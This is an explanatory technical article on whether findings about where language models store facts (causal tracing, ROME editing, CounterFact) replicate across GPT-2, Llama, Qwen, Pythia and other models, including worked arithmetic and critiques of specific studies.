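# Do Findings About Where Language Models Store Facts, and How to Edit Them, Replicate Across Models?

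## The original findings and what it takes to repeat them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and it learns facts in the process. For example, after "The Space Needle is in the city of", a GPT-style model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". That fact must be stored somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge localization is the search for the layers or weights that matter for a given fact. Knowledge editing is the attempt to change one fact by altering a few weights directly, without retraining the model.

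Two studies shaped much of the later work. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) linked facts to single units inside BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a sentence. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) linked them to a band of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicts text from left to right. Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts by changing a single matrix in that band. Both models are small and old by present standards. Newer models have different internal parts and go through further rounds of training, so it is unclear whether a method that found a fact in GPT-2 XL will find one in them. Finding out requires knowing fairly exactly what the original researchers did and what they inferred from it.

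### Inside a transformer layer

BERT and GPT-2 XL are both transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le"). Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector passes up through a stack of layers. At every layer two components each compute something and add it to the vector. For one token at layer l:

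h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h is the hidden state (the running vector), a is the output of the attention layer, and m is the output of the MLP layer ("multilayer perceptron", also called a "feed-forward network"). Because the components add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, a much later layer can still use what an earlier one contributed. The model computes its prediction from the final hidden state of the last token.

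Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. In a GPT-style model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. At the token "le", the model has access to "The Space Needle" but not to "is in the city of", so its processing of the Space Needle at that token can't depend on which fact it will need to recall.

The MLP handles each token separately, with two matrix multiplications and a nonlinear step between them:

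m = W · σ(U · x)

The input x is a normalized sum of the incoming hidden state and the attention output. The matrix U expands x into a wider vector (in BERT-base, from 768 numbers to 3,072), the fixed nonlinear function σ transforms each entry, and W maps the result back to the original width. Each entry of the wide vector is a neuron.

Dai and colleagues call a neuron of this kind a knowledge neuron if its activity contributes strongly to the right answer for one particular fact, across several wordings of that fact. They identified these neurons with a gradient-based score and found about four per fact in BERT-base. Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average.

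### Causal tracing

A researcher can often find traces of a fact in many places inside a model without learning which ones the model uses. Meng and colleagues therefore used an intervention called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on each prompt.

1. In the clean run the model reads the prompt intact, and the researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The model can no longer tell which subject it is reading about, and the probability of the right answer falls.
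3. In the restored run they keep the noise, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the damaged state with the clean one they saved. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

If the model produces the right answer again, the restored state carried information that the noise had destroyed, and the layers above could use it. Repeating the third run for each combination of token and layer shows where restoration helps.

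Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show one such map for the Space Needle prompt. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the noise has a total effect of 0.922. Suppose that restoring one particular state brings the probability back up to 0.600. (That last figure is invented, to show the arithmetic.) The indirect effect of the state is the rise it produces:

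0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599

The normalized indirect effect divides this rise by the total effect, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

0.599 / 0.922 ≈ 0.65

Meng and colleagues average the raw version over many facts, while Hase and colleagues use the normalized one. A second invented fact, on which the model is less sure, has probabilities of 0.120 clean, 0.020 corrupted and 0.085 restored. Its normalized effect is again 0.65, but its raw effect is only 0.065, about a ninth of the first fact's. A raw average therefore gives more weight to facts on which the model is confident. It can also make a confident model look more sharply localized than a less confident one, even when both recover the same share of the probability they lost.

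### What the traces of GPT-2 XL looked like

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points, a little under half. They named this region the early site. A second region, the late site, lies in the top layers at the last token of the prompt. The late site is unsurprising, because the model's answer is about to be read from there. The discovery was that hidden states in the middle of the network, at a token several words before the answer, also had strong effects.

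The next step was to restore only the MLP output or only the attention output. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect. Restoring it around layer 32 raised the average probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted level and a larger gain than the MLP peak at the last subject token.

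For these component figures, the authors restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP or attention output did almost nothing. They plotted each result near the middle of its window. The results therefore apply to a stretch of layers, about a fifth of the network's depth, and cannot locate a fact in a single layer.

Individual cases also vary a fair amount around the average. For the fact that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and the last token, "Electric", had little effect. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". In one case, a prediction of which instrument someone played, no token of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing".

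Another experiment tested whether the MLP layers cause the effect or are only near the components that do. It restored a hidden state as before, but froze the MLP outputs above it, at the same token, at their corrupted values. Restoring the low layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring the higher layers mostly still did. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern. A clean state low in the network therefore seems to help because the middle MLP layers convert it into something useful, a process that seems to be finished by the higher layers.

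From this, Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism in which each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs remembered properties of it. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention near the top then copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, so their hypothesis is less specific about depth than many summaries suggest. They traced two smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) as well, and found broadly the same pattern, though the peak moved from model to model, and attention in the first layers played a more visible part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

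### ROME and the MLP as a memory

Tracing changes activations, which last for only one run. To find out whether facts are stored in the weights, Meng and colleagues built an editor called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes W, the second matrix of one MLP. In GPT-2 XL, they edited layer 18.

ROME treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the wide vector σ(U · x) that enters W, and its value is the vector Wk that comes out. If "Space Needle" yields roughly the same key whenever it turns up in a text, then the output of W for that key is what the layer recalls about the Space Needle. Put all the keys that the layer has to serve side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. ROME assumes that training has made W the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V, which is the same as assuming

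W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

The editor now wants a new matrix W′ that returns a chosen value v′ for one key k′ and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible. So it minimizes ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k′ = v′. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k′ᵀ.

Subtract the first equation from the second, and write C for K Kᵀ:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k′)ᵀ

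Putting this into W′k′ = v′ settles what Λ has to be:

Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / (k′ᵀ C⁻¹ k′)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns. The denominator is a single number. The whole change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it is "rank one", meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. This pattern is noticeable enough that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, uses it to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

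A small example shows how an edit affects other memories. Let W and C both be the two-by-two identity matrix, let the key be k′ = (1, 0) and let the new value be v′ = (0, 2). Before the edit, the layer returns (1, 0) for this key, so the gap to the new value is (−1, 2). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 2). The change has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and the new matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

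The new matrix returns (0, 2) for the key (1, 0), as intended, and still returns (0, 1) for (0, 1). But the output for (1, 1) changes from (1, 1) to (0, 3), the full shift of (−1, 2), because that key overlaps with the edited one. In general, the output for any other key k moves by Λ times the number k′ᵀC⁻¹k, so it stays the same only if that number is zero.

The matrix C determines which other keys the edit leaves unchanged. It records how the layer's keys vary together, and ROME estimates it from 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia. Suppose the two coordinates tend to be active at the same time, so that C has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The same edit then produces a matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (2, 0). This matrix still returns (0, 2) for the edited key, but the output for (1, 1) shifts half as much as before, and the output for (0, 1), which did not change before, shifts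 by (0.5, −1). Keys like (1, 1) are common under these statistics and keys like (0, 1) are rarer, so the formula shifts unintended changes from common keys to rarer ones.

To compute the key k′, ROME runs the model on the subject's name preceded by several short random prefixes and averages the wide vectors at the name's last token. To compute the value v′, it optimizes for a vector that, as the MLP's output at that token, makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new fact enters the procedure only through this optimization, which can produce any vector that steers the layers above to the desired word, whether or not the old fact was stored in this layer. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence about where the fact was stored than it first appears.

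### CounterFact and the original scores

Meng and colleagues built a benchmark called CounterFact to score their edits. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a fact with a false replacement. One record, for instance, moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the prompt for the edit, two paraphrases of that prompt (such as "Gazi University is headquartered in"), and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other institutions in Ankara whose location the edit should not change. Each of the three kinds of prompt provides one measure of the edit.

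- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the edited prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Specificity is the share of neighbour prompts on which the old object, which is still correct there, keeps the higher probability.

Meng and colleagues computed their published scores on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. Fine-tuning here means training one MLP matrix further on the new fact in the ordinary way, and the constrained version limits how far any weight can move.

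| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
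| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Every editor in the table can make the model produce the new object, but they differ in the other two columns. Plain fine-tuning also changes the model's answers about neighbouring subjects, and constrained fine-tuning fails to carry the edit over to paraphrases. ROME does well on both measures, scoring only three or four points below the unedited models on specificity.

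Unedited GPT-2 XL already passes 22% of the efficacy tests, because it sometimes ranks the false object above the true one. All three measures compare only two probabilities, so a model that gives Glasgow 2%, Ankara 1% and some third city 60% still passes. The margins between the two are more informative. After ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, the new object led by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts and by 62.7 on paraphrases. On neighbour prompts, the correct object led by only 5.0 points before the edit and 4.2 after it.

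On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. ROME scored 99.8 on the edited questions and 88.1 on paraphrases of them. On unrelated questions, which test specificity, it scored 24.2, the same as the unedited model. The authors gave this result little weight because the unrelated questions come from a very wide pool, and damage is more likely close to the edited fact.

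All these scores come from making one edit at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and left editing many facts at once to its successor, MEMIT.

### Four claims in one result

The 2022 work contains at least four claims, and testing one may not confirm or refute the others. It is often cited as a single finding, that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers and can be edited there.

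The recall claim is that a given model retrieves facts at a particular location. The direct evidence for this comes from causal tracing, which is run on one model at a time.

The shared-site claim is that other models use the same site, but "same" can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists several ways in which a component in one model can correspond to a component in another. The two may do the same job, sit at the same absolute or relative depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to the same kinds of neighbours, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Components can match in some of these ways and not in others. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in small models trained from nine different random starting points. The heads always emerged at about the same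 point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position varied considerably more.

For facts, too, it is unclear what counts as the same site in two models. ROME edits layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, about 38% of the way up, whereas its default in GPT-J, according to Hase and colleagues, is layer 6 of 28, about 21%. If those count as the same site, the claim is about a function at a loosely defined depth. That claim is reasonable, but it is much harder to refute than one about a specific depth, so a replication should state which of the two it is testing.

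The edit-site claim is that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it. To support this, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, well inside the early site. This compares an average over traces with an average over edits, so it doesn't show whether a fact that traces to an unusual layer is also easier to edit there. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, which need not be where an intervention can best change the output.

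The last claim, about knowledge, is that an edit changes what the model knows as well as the words it produces. Meng and colleagues write on their project page that "Knowing differs from saying", and they treat generalization together with specificity as the mark of knowing. Their best evidence compares two edits that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. After an edit to the attention weights near the late site, GPT-2 XL repeated the new sentence but still wrote about France when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?" After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome.

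"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" lists among ROME's limits that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A person who learned one would know the other, which suggests that ROME changes something a little narrower than knowledge in the everyday sense. Testing each fact with two paraphrases and ten neighbours does little to check for that broader knowledge.

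Some of the four claims could hold on a new model while others fail. The model might show the same traces as GPT-2 XL while ROME fails on it because someone tuned the search for v′ badly, which would not count against the recall claim. Or ROME might score close to 100 on a model whose traces point to attention. The editor would then appear to work, but the reason for its choice of layer would be in doubt.

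### Three ways to repeat a finding

Researchers do not agree on what to call a repeated experiment. The US National Academies, quoted in the 2020 paper *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, use "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the original data and code, and "replicability" for studies of the same question with new data. Other authors swap the two terms. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) sorts repeated experiments by what stays fixed, which is more useful here. Three cases come up for findings about facts in language models.

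Someone can rerun the original experiment with the same code, model and facts, or write new code from the published description. This catches bugs and results that depended on a lucky sample of random noise. It is practical because Meng and colleagues released their code and data. But even a perfect rerun on GPT-2 XL doesn't show whether the findings hold for any other model.

Researchers can apply the method to another model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced CounterFact facts in 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies tracing to models that generate text by filling in masked positions. The nearest category in Desai and colleagues' scheme is direct replication, which keeps the hypothesis and design but changes the implementation.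 The fit is loose because the model is part of the experimental setup in most machine learning research, but here it is the object of study. If tracing gives a different result in Qwen, the result for GPT-2 XL is unaffected, but Qwen is a counterexample to the claim that models store facts at the same site.

It is also hard to keep the method the same when the model changes. The noise has to suit the new model's token vectors, and Meng and colleagues had to adjust it for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The facts have to be ones that the new model gets right. A window of ten layers covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but well over half of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model that Choe and colleagues tested. Tracing with a window that covers so much of the model could hardly separate an early site from a late one.

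Some later studies also measure recovery differently. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) examines models that send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. It measures recovery as the true object's logit minus a false object's logit, where logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Restoring a state can widen this gap while both objects remain very unlikely, in which case the new measure might show a large effect where the original would show almost none.

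The third option is to test the claim by a different method. Besides tracing, Choe and colleagues ran a knockout test on their models, in which they set the attention or MLP contributions at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers and checked how many plausible answers remained. Tracing tests whether restoring a clean state is enough to bring back the right answer in an otherwise damaged run, while a knockout tests whether an undamaged model needs the component. If a model stores a fact in several places, restoring any one of them may be enough to recover the answer, and the model may still answer correctly when any one of them is removed.

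Desai and colleagues use the term "conceptual replication" for testing a claim with a new method. They rank it above other kinds of replication and advise that its results should generally prevail in a conflict. That advice seems right for claims about benchmark accuracy but is risky for claims about where a model stores a fact. Two methods that disagree may have measured different things, and researchers have to rule that out before either result can overturn the other.

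## Causal tracing repeated on other dense language models

GPT-2 XL is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its weights. Meng and colleagues themselves were the first to repeat causal tracing on other dense models: GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused the prompts from GPT-2 XL and dropped those on which the larger model predicted a different word. The early and late sites appeared in all four models.

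Some details differed between models. In GPT-NeoX, restoring a hidden state before the last subject token made the right answer less likely, whereas in GPT-2 XL it had little effect. The attention layers with strong effects were also closer to the input. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer layers has to process the subject's name in a layer or two because it can't spread the work over more. This explanation fits GPT-J, which has 28 layers, better than GPT-NeoX, which has 44, close to GPT-2 XL's 48. It also fits poorly with GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24), in which Choe and colleagues later found no clear attention effect at the last subject token.

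Layer layout may be a better explanation than depth. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, while GPT-2 runs attention first and feeds its output to the MLP. Neither research group separated the effect of layout from that of depth. Meng and colleagues published these comparisons as plots, so the shapes of the traces are easier to compare than their strengths.

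### Seventeen models and three tests

Choe and colleagues' 17 models include GPT-2 in four sizes, GPT-J, three Llama 3 models from Meta (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and five Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba (0.5 to 14 billion). The other four are distilled models from DeepSeek, which trained existing Qwen and Llama models further on text generated by its much larger reasoning model, R1. For each model, the researchers sampled 100 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly and focused on the last subject token.

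The first of Choe and colleagues' three tests was ordinary restoration, as in the 2022 work. The early MLP site mostly reappeared in the GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring the early attention layers also had large effects. They conclude in their main text that attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall in Qwen, but their appendix makes the weaker claim that attention and MLP layers contribute jointly across the Qwen family.

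Two other papers support the milder version. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traces Qwen2.5-7B and finds that the early MLP site is the main one and early attention comes second. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) applies attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each state. It finds that early attention and early MLP layers both matter at the subject's tokens in every language model tested. So the effect of early attention at the subject may not be peculiar to Qwen, although Choe and colleagues' plots suggest that it is larger there.

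The second test was severing, the 2022 experiment in which researchers restore a hidden state but freeze one component at its corrupted values. To choose which layers to cut, Choe and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient of the layers' effects. This measure of inequality is 0 when all layers have the same effect and approaches 1 when one of many layers has all of the effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart, the attention effect was heavily concentrated in the fourth layer. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, it was spread more evenly.

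Cutting the most concentrated layers reduced the average indirect effect by these amounts:

| Model | MLP cut | Attention cut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

The severing test suggests that Qwen recalls facts through its MLPs, even more clearly than GPT-2 XL does. Researchers would have reported a successful replication if they had run only this test, but a failed one if they had run only the restoration test.

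Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how attention works. If one attention layer is severed, another may carry the same information to the same place, whereas an MLP works on a single token, so severing it interrupts the processing directly. They conclude that severing understates the role of attention. That may be right, but it would weaken Meng and colleagues' case for the MLPs, which rested partly on the finding that severing attention made little difference. The explanation also doesn't account for why severing attention reduces the effect by 31% in GPT-2 XL and only 8% in Qwen, when restoration had pointed to attention in Qwen.

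Both results could be correct. Suppose early attention layers put together the subject's name and the MLPs just above them look up facts about it. Restoring the attention output would then help, because those MLPs would receive a clean name, but cutting the MLPs would still destroy the effect.

Another experiment from the same study used 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token, so there were no pieces of a name to put together. Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart still had stronger early attention effects than the GPT models. Gathering the pieces of a name therefore can't fully explain the difference, though attention can do other useful work at the subject, since a token also attends to itself. In all the models, the token right after the subject became more important in this setting, perhaps because a one-token subject leaves less room to build up information before the next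 token.

The third test was the five-layer knockout at the last subject token. To score it, the researchers took the model's 50 most likely tokens and counted how many had a similarity of at least 0.7, according to a separate language model, to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The pair "computer" and "laptop" passes at 0.71, while "student" and "school" fails at 0.65. The score measures whether the model still associates the subject with related words, which is broader than whether it can complete one particular fact.

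Knocking out early MLP layers caused a large drop in most GPT models, in Llama-3.2-1B and in Llama-3.1-8B. In most Qwen models, knocking out early attention caused a marked drop too. The authors trust this test more than severing because it blocks a component's output completely. But a five-layer knockout is more severe in some models than in others, covering almost a third of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B and about a tenth in Qwen-2.5-14B.

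Some models differed from others in their family. GPT-2 Large had a strong early attention effect under restoration, unlike the GPT-2 models just below and above it in size. Llama-3.2-3B's result depended on the test. It had no clear attention effect under restoration, yet lost the most from an attention knockout. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results that the paper leaves to future work. A rule such as "Llama uses MLPs and Qwen uses attention" therefore fails for some models in the sample.

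### What further training does to the trace

Further training mostly didn't change where causal tracing found effects in the distilled models. The DeepSeek models built on Qwen had early attention and MLP effects, and the one built on Llama had no clear attention effect at the last subject token, so each resembled the model it came from. This suggests that whatever makes Qwen different was in place before DeepSeek's training.

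*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports this with a different procedure. It compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained only to predict text, with the "instruct" version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. The experiment swaps hidden states between true and false statements about cities, and the important locations are almost identical in the two versions. However, the object is already in the prompt, so the experiment is closer to testing how the model recognizes a true statement than how it recalls a missing word.

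Results on newer models are more mixed. *Moir* (2026) proposes a new way for editors to estimate the matrix C. To decide which layers to edit, it traces three recent models, including OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. Each trace started with 100 CounterFact prompts and used only those on which the noise lowered the right answer's probability by more than one percentage point.

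| Model | Layers | Peak layer, base | Peak layer, instruct | Prompts kept (base, instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 32 | 11 | 12 | 52, 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 4 | 62, 58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8 | 14 | 48, 41 |

All the peaks lie in the first two-fifths of the network, which loosely agrees with the 2022 work. But these traces restore whole hidden states, so they can't show whether MLPs or attention produced the effect, and they don't settle the question about Qwen.

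The depth of the peak varies a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B peaks about an eighth of the way through its layers and OLMo2-7B about a third of the way, although both have 32 layers. The peak is in almost the same place before and after instruction training in those two models, but differs by six layers in Qwen3-8B. That difference is weak evidence that the peak moved, because there were fewer than 50 usable prompts and the base version of Qwen3-8B has a broad curve, with a normalized effect of 0.831 at layer 8 and 0.695 at layer 14.

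*Moir* also describes Qwen3-8B as having the sharpest concentration of the three, because its effect reaches 1.11. This is doubtful, since Qwen3's curve is higher but also flatter than Llama's. In the instruct version of Qwen3-8B, the tenth-ranked layer still has an effect of 0.697, or 63% of the peak, compared with 28% in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B.

An average above 1 means restoring one state often made the answer more likely than in the clean run. The normalization makes this easy when the model was unsure in the clean run. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.020 in the clean run, 0.005 in the corrupted run and 0.035 after restoration (invented figures). Restoration raises the probability by only three percentage points, but the normalized effect is 0.030 / 0.015 = 2, twice a full recovery. A few such facts can raise the average for a whole model.

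### Does the attention design matter more than size?

If Qwen differs from the GPT models, its attention design is an obvious possible cause. An attention layer has several heads. Each head uses queries and keys to determine which tokens to draw on, and values to determine what to take from them. In the older design, multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head.

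Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention a model uses determines how concentrated its mechanisms are, and matters more than the number of parameters. The study compares three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with three models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, which use multi-head attention. The models range from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Venkatesh tested three skills: continuing a repeated sequence, working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object, and recalling facts.

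To test factual recall, Venkatesh wrote 493 prompts with one-token answers and removed attention heads one at a time, most damaging first, until the model had lost 80% of its accuracy. The test used two sets of facts for each model, all those the model recalled correctly and the smaller set that every model in its family recalled correctly.

| Model | Heads removed, model's own facts | Heads removed, shared facts |
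|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 |

The contrast on shared facts is striking, but the results on the models' own facts undercut the paper's title. On those facts, the number of heads for Pythia falls from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grow, so size seems to matter a great deal. Pythia-6.9B also has a bottleneck there, since removing the attention heads in layer 16 destroys its accuracy. Venkatesh's statement that multi-head models have no comparable bottleneck rests on the 84 shared facts, which even the smallest Pythia model knows.

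The head counts are also not directly comparable because, as Venkatesh notes, removing one KV head disables every query head that shares it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two KV heads per layer, so removing one KV head disables half of a layer's attention. Pythia-1.4B has 16 independent heads per layer, so 50 heads equal about three layers. Counted in layers, the gap on shared facts is roughly six to one instead of fifty to one. For the largest models on their own facts, the order reverses, because four Pythia-6.9B heads, at 32 per layer, equal an eighth of a layer, while one Qwen2.5-7B KV head, at four per layer, equals a quarter.

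Venkatesh reports conflicting results for the smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table and one sentence of the text give one as the number of heads that must be removed to break recall, but another sentence gives eight. This matters because the paper claims a sudden "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, from needing several removals to needing only one. If the table is right, the head counts show no transition. Another result supports eight. Removing all the heads in layers 0 and 4 together leaves the model with 12.7% accuracy, down from about 54% (worked back from the paper's other figures), so it loses about 77% of its original accuracy. It would be odd if removing a single head did more damage than removing every head in two layers.

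Results from layer 0, the first layer, provide evidence for a transition without relying on this count. When attention there was removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 97.2% of its accuracy on facts and Qwen2.5-7B lost 92.8%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 36.4%. The text attributes these losses to removing the top KV head, while the table's caption attributes them to removing all the layer's heads, so this experiment is not fully clear either. Venkatesh concludes that factual recall in the two larger models runs through a bottleneck at layer 0.

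A model may need its first layer for almost everything, though. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured how well the models still predicted ordinary text. Deleting most middle layers did surprisingly little damage, but deleting the first was catastrophic. They regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that only the first layer is crucial. Venkatesh's own results point this way too, since the first layer (layer 0) contains the most important head for the two-person task in both larger Qwen models. As a control, Venkatesh removed heads in other layers and found no such damage. This shows that layer 0 is special, but not that it is special to facts, which would require measuring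 how well the model still predicts unrelated text after the same removal.

This objection doesn't explain everything. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers, including the MLP, while Venkatesh removed only attention, and in the two larger Pythia models, removing any single layer's attention reduced performance on the shared facts by at most 30%. The families do seem to differ at layer 0, possibly again because of their layout. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token and works normally when attention is off. In Qwen, the first MLP receives the attention output, and removing that output disturbs everything above it. GPT-2 would be a good test because it combines multi-head attention with the same sequential layout as Qwen. If removing attention from its first layer did similar damage, grouped queries would not be needed to explain the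 result.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. The prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions. Llama 3 provides a partial check because it uses grouped-query attention, yet Choe and colleagues found mostly early MLP effects in it. They also compared MLP width, number of heads, tokenizer type and vocabulary size, but none of these alone separated the models with an attention effect from those without. Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B have MLPs of nearly the same width, but only the Qwen model shows the attention effect.

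The Llama result counts against the idea that grouped-query attention moves recall from MLPs into attention. It is weaker evidence against Venkatesh's claim, which is about how many heads matter. Venkatesh's experiment never switched off an MLP, so it can't show that Qwen stores facts in attention. Removing layer-0 attention may make the model fail because the MLPs in later layers no longer receive a usable representation of the subject.

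### Specialized heads in Llama, and prompts that contain the answer

A separate replication is relevant to whether grouped-query attention concentrates the work in a few heads. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. They turned CounterFact records into prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 Small copied the word from the prompt in 96% of 10,000 cases.

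They looked for where this choice takes place with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the contents of earlier layers to show which words score highest there. Attention contributed more to the outcome than the MLPs. Two heads in the last layers accounted for about 70% of the total effect against copying. These heads attended to the false word and lowered its score, but did little to raise the true word's score. When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five, GPT-2 Small gave the factual answer in 50% of cases instead of 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised its rate of factual answers from 30% to 50%.

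Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated this work, starting with the data. They found that when the false sentence was absent, GPT-2 Small completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly and Pythia-6.9B completed 9,137, although the original paper states that each model completed all of its prompts correctly. After filtering the prompts properly, the team reproduced the main findings on both models. The results for the two GPT-2 heads replicated well, and strengthening those heads raised the factual share from 5% to 46%.

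On Llama 3.1 8B the result was much weaker. The team found one head that clearly promoted copying, while support for the factual answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head, or strengthening the two most helpful factual heads, raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%. This is the opposite of what Venkatesh's claim would predict, since Llama 3.1 8B has grouped-query attention and little specialization, while Pythia-6.9B, which is similar in size but has multi-head attention, has a handful of heads that matter. However, the task is different, and the logit lens may work badly on Llama. It detected almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final scores appeared in the last layer. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the specialized heads are missing or their method failed to find them.

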